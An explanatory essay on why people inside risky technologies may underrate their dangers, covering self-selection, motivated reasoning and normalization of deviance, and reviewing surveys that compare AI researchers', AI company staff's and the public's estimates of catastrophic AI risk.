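# Why People Inside a Risky Technology May Underrate Its Dangers: Self-Selection, Motivated Reasoning and the Normalization of Deviance

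## What does it mean for insiders to be too optimistic, and what could make them so?

People who build or run a hazardous technology often rate its dangers lower than other people do. Most radiation experts, for example, consider nuclear power and nuclear waste less risky than the general public does, according to Slovic (2012) in *The perception gap*. Similar disagreements have arisen over toxic waste, genetic engineering and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Insiders may be right, since they know the technology. But they may also be predictably too optimistic. People who worried about the dangers may never have joined or may have left, pay and pride may bias the beliefs of those who stayed, and their organization may have grown used to warning signs. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have each studied some of these causes.

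An insider works in the enterprise that creates the risk. An outsider has no job, money or career in it, and could be anyone from a toxicology professor to someone who lives near the plant. Slovic's radiation experts are a wider group than insiders, because a radiation expert doesn't have to work for the nuclear industry.

### Estimates, tolerance and public statements

A risk estimate is how probable a person thinks a given harm is. Risk tolerance is how much of a given risk that person is willing to accept. An observer who sees only that someone goes ahead with a dangerous project cannot tell a low estimate from a high tolerance. Weber and Hsee (1998), in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, separate them with a formula from the theory of finance:

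WTP(X) = V(X) − b·R(X)

WTP(X) is what a person would pay for a risky option X, V(X) is the option's value to that person, R(X) is the risk he or she perceives in it, and b is the weight that each unit of perceived risk carries. Take an option worth 10. An engineer who perceives 2 units of risk and gives each a weight of 3 arrives at 10 − 6 = 4. A colleague who perceives 6 units and gives each a weight of 1 also arrives at 4. Both go ahead, and only the engineer who perceives 2 units thinks the thing fairly safe. (R is a broader quantity than the probability of one particular harm, but the separation carries over.)

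Weber and Hsee cite a 1988 study by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, which found that entrepreneurs were no more willing than other managers to take risks. They were too optimistic about the risks of their ventures, so they looked like gamblers to anyone who saw those risks more realistically. *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997) points out that better information can correct a mistaken perception of risk, whereas changing someone's preference for risk calls for work on emotional responses.

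Someone can also think the risk is high and still be willing to proceed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, in remarks reported in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), yet his company builds the technology. A high tolerance for risk would explain this, as would a large expected benefit (a high V) or a belief that the danger would be about as great if Anthropic stopped.

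A low estimate of a risk does not guarantee that people will accept it. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg asked 157 people to rate 43 risks. Across those risks, the average demand for risk reduction correlated strongly with the average rating of how bad the consequences would be (0.81), but only weakly with the average perceived size of the risk (0.17), which people judged almost entirely by probability (Sjöberg 1992, *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication*). Because these correlations compare averages, they do not show how any one person's estimate relates to that person's tolerance. But they suggest that an insider who convinces the public that an accident is improbable may still not win its consent.

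Insiders' public statements are an imperfect guide to their beliefs because incentives also affect what they say. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger voiced alarm about AI in a public post, weeks before a planned sale of the company's shares. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people thought the post was either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing". The first interpretation implies that he said what he believed and embarrassed his employer, while the second implies that the alarm served his employer. Neither settles what he privately believes. An employee worried about a contract or a lawsuit, by contrast, has an incentive to sound calmer than he is.

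"Too optimistic" may mean more optimistic than outsiders or more optimistic than the facts warrant. Only the second is an error. The radiation experts Slovic describes worry less than the public about nuclear power but more about medical X-rays and radon gas in homes, and the difference alone doesn't show which side is mistaken. When harms are frequent, we can compare people's beliefs with injury rates. Econlib, an online economics library, describes a study of 496 workers in which industries with more injuries also had more workers who called their jobs dangerous. The workers' beliefs thus reflected which industries were more dangerous, but workers in each industry may still have underestimated the danger.

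Insiders' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened can't be checked against an injury rate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe that range from 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from the AI scientist Yann LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10% to 20%, but he calls such numbers wild guesses. A claim that insiders are too optimistic about such a risk therefore has to rest mostly on whether something other than evidence lowered their estimates.

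### An engineer joins, works and leaves

An engineer who thinks nuclear reactors are fairly safe might apply to a company that builds a new type, while a classmate with the same grades who finds them frightening does not. This is self-selection, in which people join or avoid a group because of their own traits or beliefs, so the group comes to differ from the population. The company adds to the difference if it prefers candidates who sound keen. Sjöberg suggested that experts may have formed their view of the risk first and chosen their field partly because of it, contrary to the common assumption that expertise makes them calm. He and a colleague found that Swedish pupils aged 18 and 19 on courses leading to science and technology worried much less about nuclear technology than other pupils did, before they had any expert knowledge.

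Once she is at work, the engineer has a salary, friends in the next office and skills that are worth most if the reactor succeeds. Suppose a test result suggests that the reactor is dangerous. It is uncomfortable to believe that while helping to build it, and psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance. She can relieve it by resigning or, more easily, by changing her mind about the danger. Motivated reasoning is the broader habit of weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants to reach. In *Mindful Economics*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) describe several ways of doing this. She can leave a critical report unread, or read it and find grounds to discount it. She can also move her family close to the plant and later treat the move as evidence that the plant is safe, which they call self-signalling.

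Motivated beliefs lean towards what the believer would like to be true. Unlike ordinary mistakes, which are either random or follow fixed habits of thought that careful people can learn to avoid, they are hard to prevent by being clever. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments by Dan Kahan and others in which the people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy were less self-serving than others in their reasoning on neutral questions, but more so on politically charged ones. A brilliant engineer may likewise be unusually good at explaining away a bad test result.

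Some of what lowers her estimate may come from her organization. Say a valve leaks slightly more than the design allows. The team studies it, judges it tolerable and carries on, and nothing happens. The next leak is a little larger, and the team now has a record of leaks that did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually redefines signals of danger as acceptable. Near misses, events that stopped short of disaster partly by luck, can contribute if people count them as successes. So can production pressure, the pressure from schedules, budgets or competitors to keep going. Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" but found an agency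 that consistently followed its own decision procedure. An engineer who arrives after the leaks have become routine adopts the team's low estimate without having to suppress any doubts.

Attrition, the departure of members from a group over time, can make insiders more optimistic as a group. If worried people leave a reactor's staff at a higher rate than calm ones, the average estimate of the danger among those who stay falls, even though none of them has changed her mind. A journalist who then polls the staff and treats the result as the view of everyone who has worked at the reactor shows survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by those who remain in it.

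One model from organizational psychology covers both who joins an organization and who leaves. Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that organizations attract people who resemble their members, select similar people from among the applicants and lose those who don't fit, so their members become more alike. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes this cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues tested the prediction on about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations and found that personalities do cluster by organization. But they measured personality, not beliefs about risk, and they acknowledge that research on socialization predicts the same clustering, because people who work together may grow alike.

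### Entry, change and exit

Simple bookkeeping keeps these possibilities apart. Let O be the average risk estimate among outsiders. Let J₀ be the average among everyone who ever joined, on the day of joining, and J₁ the average among those same people later (for anyone who has left, on the day of leaving). Let S be the average among those who are still there. Then

S − O = (J₀ − O) + (J₁ − J₀) + (S − J₁)

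The gap between insiders' and outsiders' risk estimates equals the difference at entry, plus the change in insiders' views while inside, plus the effect of who leaves. J₀ and J₁ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the equation holds for any numbers. In the invented cases below, outsiders put the chance of a serious accident at 20% and current insiders put it at 10%.

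| What produces the gap | Outsiders (O) | Joiners at entry (J₀) | Same people later (J₁) | Those who remain (S) | Gap (S − O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry alone | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | −10 points |
| Change alone | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | −10 points |
| Exit alone | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| A mixture | 20% | 16% | 13% | 10% | −10 points |

For exit alone, suppose half of the people who join think the risk is 30% and leave, while the other half think it is 10% and stay. In every row, a survey would show current staff putting the risk at 10% and the public putting it at 20%.

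The change term isolates the part of the gap that comes from insiders changing their minds, but it doesn't show why they did. They may have lowered their estimate from 20% to 10% because they learned how good the safety systems are, or because they wanted to worry less. If the true figure is 10%, they have learned something and the outsiders are wrong.

A researcher has to follow the same people over time to separate the terms. Weber and Milliman give the example of racetrack gamblers, who bet more on longshots after repeated losses. Their appetite for risk may grow as the day goes on, or they may come to see different horses as risky. Weber and Milliman add in a footnote that the people betting later in the day may also be different from those who bet earlier. They ruled that out in their own experiments by tracking each participant.

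Work on economics students shows the same separation in a setting without physical danger. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) compared changes in attitudes across students on different courses and found no discernible effect of studying economics on self-interest. If economists are more selfish than other people, these courses do not appear to be the cause. Goossens and Méon found that economics and business students differed from others in their belief that voluntary exchange benefits both sides, and that the difference was larger in the final year. They report both a selection effect and a learning effect. The difference grew partly because the other students increasingly rejected the belief, so O can change too.

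The cause of insiders' optimism matters because different causes call for different remedies. Suppose a thousand engineers honestly study a reactor whose true risk is 20%. Their estimates scatter around 20% because each has seen slightly different evidence, and only those with estimates below 15% apply for a job. The applicants' average estimate is then too low, even though nobody reasoned badly or wishfully. A course in critical thinking would barely change that average, but learning what the other engineers concluded could raise it. If motivated reasoning caused the gap instead, that information might do little, because people with a strong reason to disbelieve it could find a way to.

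### Danger to oneself and danger to everyone

Mining is dangerous mainly to miners. Someone who fears the danger can avoid it by not taking the job, though higher pay gives him a reason to accept it. An engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe would reach an engineer whether or not she had worked on the technology, so fear for her own life gives her little reason to turn the job down.

People may instead sort themselves by conscience. *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, a 2020 working paper, combines surveys, laboratory experiments and administrative data. It reports that work people see as immoral pays more, and that people more willing to act immorally find such work less aversive. The aversion appears to come from not wanting to be involved in the work. This is at least partly selection on tolerance for harming others. It could also be selection on risk estimates, since someone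 who thinks the harm very improbable sees less to object to. But people who worry about a danger to everyone can also be drawn in if they believe they could make the technology safer from inside, and the entry term then has the opposite sign.

Bénabou and Tirole argue that wishes distort a belief more easily when being wrong does the individual little harm. A miner who persuades himself that a cracked roof is sound may die as a result. But one engineer's opinion about a global catastrophe hardly affects whether it happens, while dreading it affects her every day. Bénabou and Tirole also describe a model in which denial spreads through a group. When other people's refusal to face bad news makes the outcome worse for everyone, the news becomes more painful to face, so each member has more reason to deny it. In the model, this effect is strongest where members share a fate they can't easily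 escape and where the disaster is rare but very bad. A lab working on a technology that could kill everyone seems to fit these conditions. But outsiders would share that fate and so have a reason for denial too. Shared fate alone therefore need not make insiders more optimistic than outsiders, though insiders also have careers at stake.

Survey questions should also distinguish risk to oneself from risk to people in general. Sjöberg randomly divided 395 people into groups and asked each group about risks to a different target. People rated the risk to themselves far lower than the risk to Swedes in general, with family and friends in between. A poll that asked reactor staff about their own danger and the public about danger to people in general could therefore find a gap even if the two groups agreed about both risks.

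## Are insiders more optimistic than outsiders?

AI researchers are clearly more positive about their technology than the public is, but it is much harder to tell whether they also think a catastrophe is less likely. We know least from surveys about the people who matter most here, the employees of the companies that build the most powerful systems.

Like radiation experts, specialists in some other fields worry less than the public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier surveys on nanotechnology and synthetic biology in which the public saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did. To see whether AI fits the pattern, these researchers at University College London (UCL) randomly selected 99,516 authors of AI papers from a large online archive and emailed them in June and July 2024. They received 4,260 usable responses.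 Of those who responded, 77% worked in universities or research organizations, so the results describe a research field in which only a minority are insiders in the strict sense.

### Benefits and harms

Among the researchers, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said that the risks outweigh the benefits. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

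Part of that 30-point gap may come from indecision. Among the researchers, 4% gave neither answer, compared with 15% of the public. If those people had no view and we exclude them, the shares become 91% (87 out of 96) and 67% (57 out of 85), and the gap shrinks to 24 points.

What remains is still large, but a verdict on the balance is not a risk estimate, because people can favour a technology for its high value as well as for its low risk. The other UCL answers suggest that value does much of the work here. Fewer than 1% of the researchers agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, against 36% of the public. When the two groups picked negative impacts from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O’Donovan and colleagues therefore speak of an "optimism gap" about benefits and a relative consensus about harms.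 (Neither group gave probabilities, so they may agree about which harms to expect and still disagree about how likely those harms are.)

Luye Bao and two colleagues measured perceived risk and perceived benefit separately. They grouped 2,352 AI scientists into profiles and compared them with members of the public. O’Donovan and colleagues give the results:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
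| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists were almost five times as likely as the public to be positive, but also about twice as likely to see both high risks and high benefits. If asked only about the balance of risks and benefits, these ambivalent scientists might give the same answer as the positive ones. The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public and also found the experts more optimistic, though both groups wanted more regulation.

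The UCL comparison is between AI researchers worldwide and the British public. Researchers who named the country they worked in listed 92 countries, and only 11% worked in the UK. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial divergence between UK-based researchers and the rest on any major issue, so nationality probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Other differences between the researchers and the public could explain more. Of the researchers, 81% were men and 71% had doctorates, and they answered most of a year after the public did. They also tend to understand the terms more technically. Comparing AI researchers with chemists or historians of similar education would better isolate how working on AI affects someone's opinion.

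### Extinction and disempowerment

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. About 3% of the answers were about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. Malicious use was the most common worry (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

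The 3% depends partly on how the coders divided answers into categories. They counted worries about "alignment and control" (whether AI will follow human values and stay under human direction) separately, at 4.0% of answers. "Advanced AI" had 2.0%, unspecified "safety" 1.6% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could fall into up to three of them. The 12% figure still overstates concern about existential risk, because some of the answers are about ordinary failures. One respondent worried about high-stakes decisions by systems that may not be aligned with our interests. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control of future systems.

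The best-known figures on catastrophe come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, with data from December 2024 that were published only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The project wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, and kept 1,580 respondents for analysis. It asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18%, because a minority gave very high numbers, with 26% of respondents putting the chance at 25% or more.

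The 3% is a share of people, while the 10% is the probability that the median respondent gave. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction in the distant future may still worry most about misinformation this year. If every researcher felt that way, AI Impacts would report a median of 10% and UCL would find nobody who named existential risk first. The UCL result is therefore weak evidence that researchers consider extinction improbable, and better evidence of what they think about when nobody has mentioned extinction.

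The AI Impacts question mentions extinction, which may lead people to take seriously a possibility they had hardly considered. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a forecast treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and conceals their uncertainty. One result of the survey supports a weaker version of this objection. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and they gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042. For the full automation of every occupation, the corresponding date was 2098. Differences in definition may explain part of the 56-year gap, but AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large. People whose forecasts depend this much on the question probably don't hold precise beliefs about extinction either.

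The extinction figures have been steadier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which AI Impacts randomly gave people one of three versions of the question, with or without conditions such as a hundred-year limit. Each version produced a median of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents also gave a median probability of 5% to "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The concern therefore persisted through small changes of wording, although every version asked for a probability and mentioned extinction or something like it.

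A third group gave much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities answered a similar question before a summit on the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Many people enter this work because they already consider AI very dangerous, and the published figures cover only attendees who agreed to share their answers. Respondents also interpreted the question in different ways. One put extinction itself below 10% and saw most of the danger in disempowerment. Another did not count a future without today's humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Some respondents may work at AI companies, but the group is not a sample of either insiders or outsiders.

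### How much could non-response change?

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 answered. UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 usable responses come to 4.3% of those invited. In both surveys, the people who didn't answer might think differently from those who did.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share p of all researchers would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and that these people are k times as likely to respond as the others. Their share among the respondents is then

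kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Across the three versions of the AI Impacts question, Portfolio reports, 51% of the respondents gave 10% or more. If the two groups are equally likely to respond (k = 1), p is also 51%. If worried researchers are twice as likely to respond (k = 2), p is 34%. Even at k = 1.05, p is just below 50%, so the true median is below 10%. It might then be 5%, since people tend to give round numbers. For the same reason, the rise in the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 may reflect a fairly small shift in opinion.

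AI Impacts has good evidence against a much larger bias, though most of it comes from the 2023 round, when 15% responded. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. It looked separately at people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of extinction, and their median answer was 5%, the same as for all respondents. So it seems safe to say that many ordinary AI researchers see a chance of several percent, though it is less certain whether the typical figure is 5% or 10%.

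AI Impacts criticizes the UCL survey for its lower response rate and for reporting no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves assume some self-selection. But even with a good deal of it, researchers who name existential risk first would still be a small minority. By the same formula, their share would fall from 3.4% to 1.7% if they were twice as likely to respond as others, and rise to 6.6% if they were half as likely.

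### What the public thinks about extinction

A fair comparison would ask the public the AI Impacts question in the same words and at the same time. Recent polls have described the risk in words, whereas AI Impacts used numbers. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for the news outlet Politico in September 2026. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, says that 55% to 65% of respondents, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian newspaper report, puts the US figure at 63%, with 17% thinking destruction almost certain, 20% seeing a substantial risk and 26% a moderate one.

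Whether these Americans think extinction is more likely than AI researchers do depends on what they mean by "substantial". Among the Americans, 37% chose "substantial" or "almost certain". If "substantial" means a chance of at least 25%, the public is more worried, since only 26% of the researchers gave a chance that high. If it starts at 10%, the researchers are more worried, because 51% of them gave at least that.

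The surveys' timing makes them even harder to compare. The researchers answered in December 2024, while Public First polled people 21 months later, within days of a widely reported resignation from Anthropic over the danger of AI. Researchers' views may also have changed in that time. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost half nevertheless expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. A sample of 103 supports only rough conclusions, but Bao and colleagues also found that the most common view among scientists combined high perceived risk with high perceived benefit.

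The public does look more worried than researchers about the speed of development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Close to 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow down the most advanced systems. But it is easier to say that AI is developing too fast than to ask for a slowdown, and only 48% of Americans supported a pause in the development of advanced AI when Public First asked about one.

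### Inside the companies

Comparing researchers in industry with those in universities is a more direct test of whether insiders are more optimistic. In the UCL survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and less likely to name the environment (0% against 2%). On these points, the people with a commercial stake seem calmer.

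No such difference appears for existential risk. Karanam reports that the 3% figure was consistent between academia and industry. But this is a weak test, because only 23% of the respondents, about 30 people, worked in industry or government, and a difference of a percentage point could easily go unnoticed in a group that small. In the 2023 AI Impacts data, researchers in industry and in academia both gave median extinction figures of at least 5%, so the typical industry researcher saw more than a negligible danger, but there could still be a moderate gap between the two groups.

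"Industry" also covers far more than frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It includes, for example, a researcher who uses AI to inspect car parts. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents staff at the frontier companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where it finds names. Neither survey can therefore show what a typical employee of a frontier company believes.

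Some employees have said publicly that they are very worried. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His figure is similar to the median in the AI Impacts survey, but it is considerably more alarming because the survey's general question also included permanent disempowerment and set no time limit. His estimate for that broader question must be at least as high and is probably higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a figure of 25%, but it is not directly comparable because it could include outcomes short of extinction.

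Hubinger's job is to make sure that AI systems align with human values. People often take such jobs because they are already worried, so his view may not represent those of the engineers who make the systems more capable. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, worked on capabilities. He spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and resigned before the September poll. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. In his account, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, insiders are more worried than their public statements suggest. But nobody else can check the conversations he reports, and he may have talked mostly with colleagues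 who shared his concerns.

Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas those at Anthropic understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the terms of the previous section, his view is that many at OpenAI estimate the risk as low, while people at Anthropic estimate it as high and carry on regardless.

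Others with experience inside these companies are unconvinced. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof and likens those that aren't to religious arguments. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes her alongside Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. Soares, who doesn't work for a company that builds frontier AI, considers human extinction the most likely outcome. Judging by Hubinger's figure alone, Soares is more alarmed than Hubinger.

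Whether insiders look optimistic depends largely on which outsiders we compare them with. An Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 15% is more optimistic than Soares but more pessimistic than the median academic in the AI Impacts survey. The comparison also depends on which insiders speak. The nonprofit Palisade Research, which published interviews with 12 current and former staff of frontier companies, found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Such interviews show that some insiders are deeply alarmed, but not how common that alarm is. A company with a hundred very worried employees could still have thousands who rarely think about extinction.

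## Do people who fear a technology stay out of it?

Economists have shown in several ways that people who are more willing to accept danger tend to take more dangerous jobs. There is much less evidence that people take a job because they think it is safer than others do, and only this sorting by belief would make insiders' risk estimates lower than outsiders'. Very few studies have looked directly at who enters nuclear, biological or AI work, so the case for selection in those fields rests mostly on reasoning from other occupations.

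### Two reasons to take a dangerous job

A simple model in Chikitani (2021), in *Uncertainty over Fatality Risks and the Value of Statistical Life*, contains both kinds of sorting. A worker takes or keeps a job if

w − γr̃ ≥ v

Here w is the logarithm of pay, r̃ is the worker's own estimate of the chance of dying on the job, γ is how much he dislikes each unit of that risk, and v is the value of his best alternative. A worker may accept the job because he tolerates risk well (a low γ) or because he thinks the risk is small (a low r̃).

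Suppose that four people consider a job with some chance of serious injury. The figures are invented.

| Person | Estimated chance of injury | Extra pay wanted per percentage point | Least extra pay accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, thinks it fairly safe | 1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Bold, thinks it dangerous | 3% | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Cautious, thinks it fairly safe | 1% | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cautious, thinks it dangerous | 3% | $4,000 | $12,000 |

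If the job pays $3,500 more than a safe one, only the two bold people take it. Their average estimate of the risk is 2%, the same as for all four people, so only tolerance for risk separates those who join from those who don't. At $5,000, the cautious person who thinks the job fairly safe also joins, and the average among those who join falls to about 1.7%. At $12,000 everyone joins, and the average returns to 2%. Pay can therefore change whether the workforce's average estimate is lower than the whole group's, even if no one's beliefs change.

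### Bold people in dangerous jobs

Single parents have a strong reason to avoid a job that might kill them. In *Worker Sorting and the Risk of Death on the Job*, DeLeire and Levy (2004) used family structure as a proxy for willingness to trade safety for wages, and modelled how workers choose between occupations based on danger and other characteristics. Among both men and women, single parents were the most averse to risk. Differences in the risk of death explained about a quarter of the tendency of men and women to work in different occupations.

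The most natural interpretation of this is sorting by tolerance. A roofer raising a child alone may think a fall is just as likely as a childless colleague does, but have more to lose from one. This interpretation isn't certain, because there is some evidence that family responsibilities also make workers perceive more danger in their jobs, and nobody asked these workers what they thought the risk was.

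Smokers choose riskier jobs than nonsmokers and suffer more injuries even in jobs with the same measured risk. But they receive less total pay for the risk they bear. If smokers differed only in minding danger less, they would face the same job offers as everyone else and should earn more for risk by taking the more dangerous jobs. One explanation is that employers raise pay less steeply with risk for smokers because smokers have more accidents.

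In *Cigarette Smoking, Seatbelt Use, and Differences in Wage-Risk Tradeoffs*, Hersch and Viscusi (1990) measured the risk that workers perceived in their jobs. From the extra pay that went with that risk, they calculated that workers implicitly valued avoiding an injury that causes the loss of at least a day's work at $48,000 on average. (If an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of injury comes with $480 more pay, the implicit value is $48,000.) The figure was $81,000 for nonsmokers who wore seatbelts, but there was no evidence of a positive value for smokers who didn't wear them. Since the calculation uses perceived risk, the difference must come from smokers' tolerance for risk, from what employers offer them, or from both, and not simply from smokers thinking their jobs are safer.

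Bonin, Dohmen and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-sectional Earnings Risk and Occupational Sorting*, used a 2004 German survey in which people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Earlier work had found that such answers correlate with choices between lotteries for real money. They measured an occupation's risk by the variation in its wages that schooling, experience and time with the employer did not explain. Men who were more willing to take risks tended to work in occupations where earnings varied more, and the pattern also appeared among women and across regions.

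The risk here is to income, so the result doesn't show that the same people would accept physical danger, let alone danger to others. The survey question also partly mixes tolerance of risk with estimates of it, because a man who sees few dangers anywhere may call himself fully prepared to take risks. The respondents were already in their occupations, which may have shaped their attitudes. Bonin and colleagues cite evidence that risk preferences are stable over time, which makes this less likely, but a survey taken at one time can't rule it out.

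Sorting by risk tolerance still matters for safety, even though it does not change the average estimate of the danger. Bonin and colleagues give the example of fund managers. If a risky occupation attracts risk-tolerant managers, they then decide how much risk to take with other people's money. Similarly, a company whose engineers estimated a reactor's danger perfectly could still run the reactor closer to its limit than the public would choose.

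### People who think the job is safe

To show that people choose jobs based on how dangerous they think the work is, researchers would need to know what people believed before they accepted or refused a job. No study of dangerous work described here has that information. Chikitani comes closest, using records of Brazilian workers and their employers and a test based on deaths.

A colleague's fatal accident should raise a worker's estimate of his job's danger if he is unsure of it, and should raise it most when he is new and has little else to go on. It should not change his estimate if he already knows the danger exactly. Chikitani therefore looked at people who had the same occupation and workplace as someone who died in a work accident. Because any death causes grief and disruption, the comparison group was people whose colleague had died for reasons unrelated to work.

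A fatal work accident raised surviving colleagues' probability of quitting that year by 1.29 percentage points, or 16% of the usual level. The increase came from relatively new workers, with none among those who had been in the job for at least three years. If the accidents had made the workplaces more dangerous, even perfectly informed workers would have had a reason to quit, but Chikitani found no sign of this in non-fatal injuries, damage to equipment or the growth of the firm.

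The new workers evidently did not know how dangerous their jobs were. Chikitani argues that such uncertainty makes employees optimistic on average, because people who underestimated the danger were more likely to accept the job. This follows if people's estimates affect which jobs they take, but the quits don't demonstrate it. We would also need to know what the people who turned the jobs down believed. The experienced workers may instead be the ones who mind danger least. Chikitani tested this explanation against the extra pay for fatal risk and found that it didn't fit, but called that evidence more speculative than the finding that workers were uncertain.

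Beliefs about danger influence whether people want a job, at least when someone describes the danger clearly and the decision is hypothetical. Chikitani recounts a survey of American chemical workers, published in 1984, in which Viscusi and O'Connor told workers that a new chemical would enter their workplace. Different groups were told of chemicals that were more or less dangerous. The workers changed their estimates of the danger accordingly, and the danger also affected how much more pay they wanted and whether they would rather quit.

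Workers' beliefs about danger are often inaccurate. The earlier study of 496 workers found that people in more hazardous industries were more likely to call their jobs dangerous. But Singleton's *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life* found a negligible correlation between the risk of death that workers report and the actual risk among those without a high school diploma. The correlation is strongest among more educated workers and for certain kinds of hazard. We would expect the negligible correlation among the least educated if people who underestimate a danger end up exposed to it, but we would expect it equally if nobody told them about the danger, or if they preferred not to think about it once they had the job.

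In Brazil, new workers' ignorance of the risks seems to fade within about three years. Workers on a building site can learn from the falls and injuries they see, but an engineer who joins a project underestimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened will learn much less from experience.

### Danger pay and the people who can't refuse

Economists since Adam Smith have argued that unpleasant or dangerous jobs must pay more than comparable safe ones, a theory known as compensating wages. In the table above, an employer who needs two workers can hire them by offering $3,000 extra, but one who needs three has to offer $4,000. The third person is the marginal worker, the last one the employer has to persuade. The two bold people would have come for less, but they also receive the $4,000 because the employer pays everyone in the job the same.

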